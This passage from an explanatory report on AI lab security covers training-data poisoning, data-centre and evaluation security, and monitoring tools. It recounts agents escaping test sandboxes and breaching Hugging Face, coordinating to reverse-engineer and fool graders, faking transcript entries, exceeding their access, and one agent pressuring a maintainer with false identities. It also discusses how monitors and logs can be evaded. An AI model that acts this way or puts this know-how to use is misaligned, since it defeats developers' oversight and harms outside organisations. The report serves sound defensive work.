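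For a company that can't do everything at once, checking released models against signed checkpoints is probably a better place to start than tracking trillions of tokens of training data. The check is much simpler, and if someone can swap the model after inspection, neither the inspection nor the data records apply to the model in use.

### How one compromise reaches later models

A developer's own controls don't cover the companies that supply its data. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although researchers have studied this route much less than poisoning of the public web. An attacker inside a contractor could have much of an insider's access to post-training data without getting a job at the AI company. A contractor with several customers could also pass the same poisoned examples to all of them.

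Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies check data they buy more strictly than their own. They can't offer a proven way for a supplier to show that nobody tampered with the data before delivery, but they suggest research into records of everyone who has handled it or into cryptographic guarantees of its origin.

Attackers can also tamper with a model through AI-generated training data, because a compromised model can help produce the data for the next one. Checking that the text looks harmless may not be enough. In an experiment that Banerjee describes, researchers told a model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, though it had seen nothing about them. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model. A developer meets that condition when it trains a new version of its model on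 text from the old one, so Banerjee and Aarne advise treating such data with special care.

Developers also use AI to rewrite web pages before training on them, which can remove some kinds of poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the gibberish kind, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. A rewriting model is supposed to preserve a page's meaning, including any false claims.

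A subverted model might also deliberately interfere with its successors. In Forethought's worst case, AI does nearly all of a company's research, and a secretly loyal model makes sure that every later model has the same loyalty. The author thinks this attack could become catastrophic only once AI is as good as human experts at AI research. Inheritance through generated data is simpler and can happen without the model intending it.

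A developer that discovers a backdoor has to withdraw the affected model and then find the data that the model generated or rewrote, the later models that trained on that data, and anything those models produced in turn. Without a record of which model wrote each piece of text, the developer may have to choose between trusting all of its later models and going back to a checkpoint from before the compromise, if it can tell when the compromise happened.

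## Compute clusters as the shared base of every other asset

An AI training cluster is a group of specialised chips, called accelerators, wired together to work as one large computer. The biggest clusters have hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Developers train their models on these clusters and test and run the finished models on similar ones, often in the same building. Someone who controls the cluster can therefore reach most of the other assets a developer wants to protect.

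### What a cluster consists of

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides a cluster into four zones. NIST published the draft on 27 July as SP 800-239, a first step towards security guidelines for AI data centres.

| Zone | What happens there | What an intruder could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Accelerators prepare data, train models and run them | Weights in use, tests in progress |
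| Data storage | Disks hold everything the accelerators read and write | Training data, checkpoints, saved results |
| Access | People log in, requests arrive and outside data enters | Login details, records of requests and answers |
| Management | Administrators schedule jobs, configure machines and watch for trouble | Logs, monitoring, settings for the other zones |

The management zone connects the other zones, which appear separate on a diagram. Each computing and storage server has a small extra processor, the baseboard management controller, which connects to the management zone and works independently of the server's operating system. Administrators use it to remotely restart the machine, change its settings and update its firmware (the built-in software that starts the hardware). An intruder in the management zone might be able to reach the weights, the training data and the machines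 that run the tests, and also alter the logs that would reveal the intrusion.

Malicious firmware can survive even after a company wipes a server and reinstalls its software. Flaws in chips pose a similar problem, according to researchers at NC State (2025). Hardware sits beneath the operating system and applications, so an attack on it can defeat the protections above it, including encryption. A compromised cluster can therefore make many safeguards fail at once.

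### Theft, silent change and stoppage

Even if a company encrypts every stored file, ordinary accelerators have to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder may be able to steal the weights then. Attackers can also infer secrets from the power a chip draws or the radio waves it gives off (a side-channel attack).

A silent change to a computation does more harm to alignment assurance than theft does. Chips sometimes miscalculate without reporting an error, a fault called silent data corruption. Guo and Tomlinson write that many defective chips pass the manufacturers' tests and that the resulting errors can corrupt training data or a model's answers. They also cite research showing that an attacker can make a model much less accurate by tampering with a graphics chip's memory.

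Performance tests would probably reveal this kind of sabotage. The draft gives no example of a hardware fault that planted a backdoor, which would require a precise change and is presumably much harder than causing random damage. But an attacker who controlled the software on the accelerators could replace the model or falsify its test scores without tampering with individual calculations.

Accidental faults may also help an attacker hide. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators that each fail on average once in five years, about 55 would fail every day. Guo and Tomlinson report that failures in AI data centres occur daily and sometimes hourly, so staff who restart broken jobs all day may not suspect an intruder. One defence is to repeat some of the work on different machines and compare the results, but this uses computing time that the company could use for training.

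An attacker may only want to stop the cluster. A single failed machine can halt a training run that has lasted for weeks, and an attack on the power or cooling can shut down the whole site. Recovery could be slow because China makes most replacement generators and transformers and might delay shipping them, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a private report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

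A stoppage does not affect the accuracy of existing test results, but it can weaken assurance indirectly. For example, a company that has lost three weeks of computing time might catch up by testing less.

After a stoppage, developers restart from the latest checkpoint. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A company that saves checkpoints more often loses less work in a failure but has more copies to guard.

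### Starting with what takes longest

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March, and the task force updated it on 4 June. The standard supplements NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. The draft adds requirements to 43 of those controls, in ten families. Eleven of the 43 concern systems and communications, nine concern suppliers, and only three concern staff vetting.

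Thiergart and colleagues selected the controls by how long they take to put in place. Facilities, secure chips and a vetted workforce can take years to prepare, so a company that waits until it needs them will be too late. If a company needs a new security feature in its chips by the end of 2029 and the feature takes three years to develop, work has to start by the end of 2026. A change to access rules that takes six months can wait until the middle of 2029.

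The task force wants the early spending to give companies the option of switching to level 5 within six months of deciding to, even if they never do. Its host organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, doubts that this will happen without a special effort. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it predicts that, on the present path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach level 5.

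A company can use this rule to decide when to start a measure, but not to judge how much the measure matters. A quick fix can protect something more important than a five-year building project does. Thiergart and colleagues write that level 5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards, which this draft leaves for later versions. A developer that ordered shielded buildings while former employees could still log in would have its priorities wrong, even though it had started the slowest work first.

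The proposed design keeps the protected models on a network with no outside connection. The network contains sealed sections called Weight Enclaves, each in a single facility. All work that needs direct access to the weights, including training and research into the models' internal workings, happens in an enclave. Only tested and signed code can run there. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave, as in RAND's level 4 measures for weights.

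Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a company could stay within that limit by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. This could weaken oversight, because any monitor that reads the reasoning would have to run inside the enclave, and the company would have to store the reasoning there to examine it later.

The limit also makes it hard to train one model at several sites, which companies do because a single site may not have enough power. The sites have to keep exchanging updates, which can be about as large as the model, so a limit that delays a thief for weeks delays these updates just as long. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose that companies move large amounts of data on encrypted physical media, such as disks. They accept that this may rule out distributed training, though they mention a daily exchange of disks as one speculative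 alternative. According to Guo and Tomlinson, Microsoft, by contrast, already links distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cable so that they can train a model together almost in real time.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a chip is processing it by running the work in a trusted execution environment that even the machine's operator can't look into. Before the chip receives anything secret, it measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that only it holds. The owner of the weights checks the signature and the measurement, a step called attestation. If the software is the approved version, the owner sends the encrypted weights, which the chip decrypts inside the environment.

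The technology is particularly useful to developers that rent their computing power, because it lets them rely less on the honesty of the data centre's staff. Irregular, an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, considers it promising for protecting the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

NVIDIA, which makes many of the accelerators, advertises that it protects data and models "throughout the entire lifecycle of execution". But Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected environment in the server's CPU, a separate processor, to isolate their memory and check their code. At level 5, an accelerator should be able to protect itself even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. Thiergart and colleagues add that commercial products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks on the chip.

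Current accelerators also lack a defence against composition attacks, where someone combines several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. Firmware might prevent this by allowing operations only in an approved order. Alternatively, the chips could run only large blocks of code that engineers have verified as safe, both separately and together. Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions whether either approach would work for ordinary training and research, and whether suitable chips will be available in time.

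Attestation is useful evidence of which software ran, but, like a signature on a checkpoint, it can't show that the model's training data was clean.

### A data centre built for one job

RAND proposes a more drastic design. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published on 4 August, describes a level 5 facility that only runs trained models. It has three main protections:

- Strict partitions separate the parts of the system, so a break-in to one part doesn't open the others.
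- Data diodes, which are hardware links that carry data in only one direction, control what passes between the parts.
- Formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification, cover the most sensitive components and the rules for communication between partitions.

A proof of this kind covers cases that testers might never try, but it doesn't show that the specification itself is right. Formal methods are much easier to apply to small, simple components, which is one reason RAND wants the facility to have as few features as possible.

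In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, slides from a March talk, Comer and Young (2026) describe similar choices. They began with the losses they wanted to prevent, then removed every step and feature the data centre could do without. Their design has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight control over what enters the building. Users have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

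RAND believes that companies could build such a facility now with proven technology, but it recommends the design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Most customers wouldn't accept the limited connectivity and fixed software. RAND also calls for detailed design and prototypes, so the claim that the facility would withstand attacks by a leading state still has to be tested in practice.

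Fixed software helps with alignment assurance because it makes it easier to show that the model in use is the one that passed the tests. But it also makes it harder for a developer to update its safeguards after discovering a flaw in them. A data centre that only runs models also depends on models trained elsewhere, so if an attacker has already subverted a model during training, the facility will protect the subverted version.

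### Which gaps matter most

Three other analyses focus on what current data centres lack. A draft by Guo and Tomlinson compares AI clusters with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. AI clusters pack accelerators more densely, take in more outside data and often answer requests from the public, so they need stronger protection at their entry points and more monitoring. The draft describes 14 groups of threats and proposes remedies such as requiring a person to approve a model before deployment, which would help prevent the accidental release of an untested version.

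The Foundation for American Innovation looked at single-owner training clusters and found six main gaps in widely used security standards. One is that most traffic flows between machines inside the cluster, in such volume that ordinary inspection tools may not keep up. Another is that staff who suspect a break-in have to weigh investigating it against the cost of idle accelerators.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, names three neglected kinds of attack: side channels, tampering with hardware before delivery, and moving stolen weights out of the building. The paper draws on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security.

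| Work | Scope | Gaps it stresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | AI data centres, mainly against states | Side channels, hardware suppliers, removal of weights | A detailed standard, which it asks governments to develop |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Training clusters with one owner | Management network, firmware, checkpoints, internal traffic | Shared clusters and those that only run models |
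| Thiergart and colleagues | Level 5 measures that take years | Chip security, staff vetting, screening of outside data | Distributed training, and whether private vetting is enough |
| Guo and Tomlinson | The computing environment | Firmware, which they call one of the most significant threats | Buildings, power and cooling, staff |
| RAND | Running trained models at level 5 | Theft and manipulation by leading states | Training, and most commercial uses |

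The sources agree most clearly about hardware, firmware and suppliers. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* reports a Lava Labs ranking of ten risks that also puts firmware and hardware integrity first. The top five all lie below the operating system, where they are hard to detect and can affect a whole cluster.

IAPS, the Foundation for American Innovation, and Guo and Tomlinson also agree that no established security standard was designed for AI data centres. The foundation recommended adapting existing controls, such as SP 800-53, and Thiergart and colleagues did so the following month. IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, which supports the task force's emphasis on long projects.

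This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the people involved overlap. Asher Brass Gershovich, who co-wrote the IAPS report, also led RAND's study of research secrets, and the task force took its security levels from RAND. Staff from RAND, NIST and the task force spoke in the same session of a workshop held by NIST (2026) in July. The recommendations rest mostly on expert judgement and comparisons with older standards, and none includes a measurement of how much safer a cluster became after following it.

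The proposals differ most in how much a company would have to change. The foundation advises developers to isolate the management network, vet firmware suppliers, and treat checkpoint storage as one of the most sensitive systems. These are fairly modest changes that a developer could begin making with its existing cluster. Level 5 would require new buildings and new chips, and RAND's inference centre would also require different customers.

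### The limits of protecting compute first

The case for starting with compute is that one defence can protect many assets. Securing the management network helps to protect the weights, training data, logs and test results, while securing the store of test results protects little else. Money spent on protecting the other assets may be wasted if an intruder can reach them all through the cluster. This is a good argument for protecting management networks, firmware and checkpoints early, but it doesn't show that a developer should finish securing its clusters before protecting anything else.

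One limit is that some people need access to do their jobs. Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorised people for sensitive operations on the weights and let only the most thoroughly vetted staff, rechecked every 13 months, enter protected areas without an escort. But a private company can't investigate people the way a government can, and the draft leaves open whether vetting can protect against a leading state without government help.

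AI agents can be insiders too. Thiergart and colleagues intend level 5 mainly for a company close to automating AI research, whose models would write and run experiments inside the protected network. An air gap doesn't keep out a model that already works behind it. The draft confines those experiments to restricted environments but leaves measures specifically against misaligned AI to later versions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), issued in October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, addresses part of this problem. It deals with agents that break their operators' controls without instructions from anyone and, among other steps, advises developers to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work.

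Securing the cluster also does not protect against poisoned data, because a secure cluster will train on it just as it would on clean data. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until automated screening has cleared it, with people reviewing suspicious items. The company would record which version of the detector had checked each batch, so that it could repeat the check when detectors improved. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that even the best current screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

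Finally, a cluster's defences protect only what stays in the cluster. In a talk called *Security*, the leader of the SL5 project said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own hardware. A company can fix that by moving the files into the cluster, but it can't confine research secrets there, because employees still know them when they leave work. Staff messages can also contain secrets, and better data centre security would not have stopped Cathedral's agents from reaching Anthropic's staff messages.

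## Evaluation infrastructure and the trustworthiness of test results

A developer can test a model on a well-protected cluster and still get a false result, because the model may be able to interfere with the test. In July 2026, OpenAI models looking for ways to cheat on a test broke out of the environment meant to contain them and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

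### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation has five parts that need protection, and damage to any one of them can make the result worthless.

| Part | What it does | What a compromise costs |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test items | Give the model problems it hasn't seen | The score may reflect memory instead of ability |
| Isolated environment | Keeps the model away from answers, other test runs and the outside world | The model may look up or share answers, and may harm outsiders |
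| Grader | Turns the model's work into a score | The score no longer depends on the work |
| Stored results | Preserve scores and transcripts of what the model did | Nobody can check how the model earned its score |
| Release decision | Compares the results with the company's limits | Good evidence has no effect, or the company releases a version it never tested |

A flawed test can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the kind of test. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model that finds the answers online looks more capable than it is, so the developer may add safeguards it doesn't need. If a model fools the grader in an alignment test, the developer may think it is better behaved than it is and release it with too few safeguards. False reassurance is usually the more dangerous mistake, but an attacker who wanted to delay a rival's product might prefer to cause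 a false alarm.

Capability and alignment tests have both affected which work goes ahead at OpenAI. Evidence about its Astra model's cyber abilities mattered in August because the company's safety framework committed it to pausing development at the "Critical" threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said on 26 August that the company was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs and evaluations. If a faulty grader hid problems in those evaluations, OpenAI might go ahead with the large run too soon.

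### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each one, an AI agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, and had no direct internet access. But they could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. Agents in different sandboxes shared this service. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following dates, all in 2026.

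| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the shared service. An internal team notices some of this at about the same time. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run take control of the service. A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | The service fails under the agents' activity. OpenAI finds the break-in, rebuilds the service and resumes testing. |
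| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads the company to connect its agents to the intrusion. It tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly. |
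| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. |

The June alert was accurate. Responders traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff who saw no need to stop the run may have thought that such activity was normal for a hacking test.

It is unclear whether stopping the run would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face two weeks later. After OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, agents took only about two days to escape again, through a different, previously unknown flaw. But the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise that agents with separate tasks had been working together, although other staff had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

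Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the same events from the victim's side. The company's monitoring, which uses AI to sort through alerts, detected the intruder. Hugging Face then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but it found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that other developers build on.

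OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to its own agents. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, according to the technical report's timeline, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data.

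### What the agents wanted, and what their scores were worth

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had gone to Hugging Face for test solutions, but an outside investigation later found a more complicated motive. For that investigation, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the grader worked.

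The agents already had the answers when they attacked Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that the agents took less than four hours to find a general way of producing the right flag. But a published paper about ExploitGym led them to expect that the grader would also check whether they had got the flag through the intended weakness. They attacked largely in the hope of learning how to fool that check.

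OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include the check. The company concludes that none of this improved the agents' scores. That provides limited reassurance, because METR understands that the grader would have accepted a flag obtained by cheating. A passing score from such a run wouldn't show that the model could do the task.

Some of the tasks may have no legitimate solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If a model suddenly passes several of the 198 in future, its developer should look for cheating before concluding that the model has become much more capable.

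The message board also undermined the assumption that each run was a separate attempt. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1% chance of discovering a trick that solves its task. If 100 such agents work separately, about one will pass. If they share discoveries and the trick works for everyone, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds it and all 100 pass. The score would then reflect what the group could do, and anyone who read it as a single agent's ability would be badly misled.

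The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. Agents learned to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another, and METR found false entries of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts. The false entries were all small, mostly obvious trials. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may be compatible, because a log can accurately record a misleading output. Write-once storage would not protect against this, since it would preserve the misleading output.

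METR's findings also have limits. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the text, although METR states that any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the text. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The agents had probably learned some of this behaviour in training. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model involved and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased as training went on. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. A grader that accepts cheating during training can therefore do more harm than a single wrong score would, because the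 model may cheat in later tests too.

### Isolation as a safeguard

The isolation failed mainly because it depended on a service that many agents could reach. Each agent was designed to run in its own sandbox with no internet connection, but the shared service was a single point of failure that connected the agents to one another and, once they found a flaw in it, to the internet.

Tests of dangerous abilities rely more than usual on isolation, because developers turn off other safeguards to run them. OpenAI later found that its ordinary product instructions and software could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The models it sells are therefore probably much safer in this respect than the ones it tested. But leaving those protections on would make the test underestimate what the model could do for someone who had removed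 them.

The monitors that OpenAI uses to read models' reasoning weren't running on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system with hindsight from the incident. OpenAI has since added more layers of containment and faster ways to halt a run.

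Agents also attacked the test itself. In one run, an agent put its own software in place of a trusted component that OpenAI used to set up test targets. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run had used the replacement. In another run, an agent took over the connections to the program it was supposed to break into. A developer that isolates tests only to protect outsiders could overlook this kind of damage, because it stays within the developer's own systems.

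### Incidents at outside testers

Two organisations that test models for OpenAI also had incidents in the same month, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. One of them, the AI security company Irregular, had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The name Irregular had invented for an imaginary target matched a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the test. OpenAI attributes the break-in to the configuration mistake and a basic flaw in the site, and says it involved no sophisticated escape.

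Anthropic had a similar problem. In July, it said that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that the models hadn't technically escaped, because they had accidentally been given internet access.

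The other organisation, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most came from one agent's sustained effort, so the totals are weak evidence of how often either model would do this.

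In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and the institute contained the incident within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

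The AISI runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. GPT-5.6 Sol also used login details that another company's agent had left in public.

Perfect isolation would have prevented all of these incidents, but each organisation would have needed a different fix to achieve it. OpenAI would have needed to remove a hidden route through a shared service, Irregular to check that its settings did what it thought they did, and AISI to restrict access it had deliberately granted. A developer therefore can't tell how well an outside test is contained just by asking whether it uses a sandbox.

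Impossible tasks are another common factor in rule-breaking. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without breaking the rules. Agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. Still, checking that every task has a legitimate solution is one of the easier precautions, and AISI is adding such checks. OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken task or stop safely.

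### How often models cheat

AISI had been studying cheating before its own incident. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action outside a task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. A model that searches the internet for a solution is cheating if the task was to work out the solution on its own.

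AISI published its findings on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It had run five models through cyber tests 475 times each, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). All five tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, or about 67, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and expects that the model missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

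More capable models weren't consistently more likely to cheat. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal, which suggests developers may be able to reduce cheating. But a more capable model that cheats at the same rate as a weaker one could still do more damage, because it may find methods that are harder to notice.

When asked whether they had cheated, the models often failed to admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI found that agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the grader.

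The difference may come from the kind of cheating. Coordinating an attack over several days takes a lot of planning, which a model is likely to write down, but it can look up an answer in one step without explaining why. If so, reading a model's reasoning is more likely to catch elaborate schemes than quick shortcuts, and evaluators should also examine its actions.

AISI staff review transcripts by hand before the institute publishes results on a model's abilities. To the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results, but they can't rule out cheating that their reviews missed. Manual review also takes time that testers may not have before a release. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

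### Protecting the grader and the test data

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how well two basic defences work. It gave AI agents three machine learning projects: judging credit risk, classifying images and detecting the sentiment of short texts. In each project, the agent edited code to improve a model's score. The code that calculated the score was in the same folder, so an agent could also raise the score by changing the calculation.

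Another way to cheat was to use the test data during training. Atinafu and Cohen recorded which files each run opened and compared its reported score with one from a trusted copy of the grader. They first ran scripted attacks that tried both methods, 120 times for each of two language models at each level of protection.

| Protection | Tampering with the grader | Training on test data |
|---|---|---|
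| None | Always succeeded | Always succeeded |
| Score comes from a trusted copy of the grader | Never succeeded | Always succeeded |
| Training code can't open the test data | Always succeeded | Never succeeded |
| Both defences | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |

In attack-tree terms, a developer that locks the grader but leaves the test data open has closed only one branch of an OR.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents that were told to improve the score, without being told to cheat. These agents tried to change the grader in about half of their runs and never tried to train on the test data. Scoring with a trusted copy of the grader prevented all of the tampering from affecting the result, but increased the median running time by about 25% to 31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, using both defences added only about 2%, so the slowdown depends heavily on what the agent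 does.

The 50% figure is not a good estimate of how often a frontier model would cheat. The experiment used small open models and counted any edit to the main grading file as an attempt, including edits that may have been clumsy rather than dishonest. It also ran two types of agent equally often, so the overall rate could mean that one type nearly always edited the file and the other hardly ever did.

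The finding about defences is more useful to a frontier developer, but it assumes that agents can't break out of their environment. Atinafu and Cohen deliberately excluded such escapes from their study. A separate copy of the grader can be trusted only if the agent can't reach the machine that holds it, and the agents at OpenAI reached several machines they weren't supposed to.

### Giving outside evaluators access

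Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims with less commercial pressure to reach a favourable answer. But they may need access to some of the developer's most sensitive assets, and each new account or copy is something else to protect. If the developer refuses access for this reason, the evaluators may be unable to test the most important claims.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposes a way to manage this conflict. The paper, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, draws on 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Its matrix gives an indicative severity rating to each combination of six types of access and seven kinds of risk. The types of access range from sending a model questions to inspecting its internal workings, training data or computing infrastructure.

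Hurel and colleagues address seven risks: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, ways around its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. They match these risks with technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assign each measure to the developer, the evaluator or both.

The matrix helps a developer give each evaluator only the access a test requires. For example, someone checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests may only need to send it messages. Someone looking for a hidden backdoor may need to examine the weights, but could do so on the developer's machines, through an account that expires when the work ends. Hurel and colleagues call these principles least privilege and time-bound access. They also recommend assuming that a breach will happen, which means limiting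 in advance how much any one account can expose.

When METR visited OpenAI, for example, its investigators read sensitive transcripts on site, and OpenAI let them publish only thirty direct excerpts from the models' reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. These conditions let outsiders examine evidence that OpenAI would probably not have released publicly. They also gave the company a good deal of control over what the public could learn, so METR's statement about the redactions matters.

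Evaluators also need to keep their private test questions from the developer, which could train on them, even by accident. Running the test on the developer's machines protects the weights but may expose the questions. Running it elsewhere helps keep the questions private, but it may expose the weights unless the evaluator can access the model through an interface that keeps them with the developer.

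Hurel and colleagues published their matrix in May, before the July incidents, and its categories mainly cover how an evaluator's access could affect the developer or its model. AISI and Irregular faced a different problem, because models acted against outsiders from the testers' own systems. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and decides when a test must stop. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

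## Oversight tools: monitors, logs, halt systems and audits

OpenAI's monitoring tool correctly raised an alert in June, but the test continued because the staff who received the alert saw no need to stop it. Oversight tools prevent harm only when someone acts on their output, so a developer that relies on one has to protect every step from a model's first suspicious action to the person or system that can stop the model.

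### What each tool receives and produces

| Tool | What it receives | What it produces | Who or what acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity monitor | A model's actions, written reasoning and internal activity | Alerts | On-call staff, or an automatic halt |
| Tamper-evident log | Events from models, staff accounts and machines | A record in which later changes are visible | Investigators |
| Approval by several people | A request to do something sensitive | Permission or refusal, with names attached | The system that carries out the request |
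| Halt system | An order to stop a particular job | A block on that job | The servers that run the model |
| Audit records | Test results, logs, decisions and the reasons for them | Evidence for or against a claim | Auditors, boards and regulators |

In the activity monitoring that OpenAI described in August, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the June responders would probably have had to rule out a real breach before letting the run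 continue.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Running the most thorough investigator on everything would presumably take far more, but when detectors screen activity first, incidents they miss never reach the investigators. If the detectors caught 80% of serious incidents and the investigators recognised 95% of those, the system would catch 76%, and even perfect investigators would raise that only to 80%.

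A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent changes, but it makes them visible. In a common design, the hash chain, the software calculates a digital fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint 3 = hash(fingerprint 2, entry 3)

If someone edits a log entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. An intruder who controls the machine could recalculate the whole chain, so the company also has to copy the latest fingerprint regularly to a place the intruder can't reach. With hourly copies, the intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without leaving a mismatch.

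A hash chain doesn't help with events that nobody logged. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, cites Nian and colleagues, who observed that records of AI agents often leave out errors, retries, approvals and handovers between agents, and that few such records are protected against silent changes. Like write-once storage, a hash chain also preserves entries that were misleading from the start.

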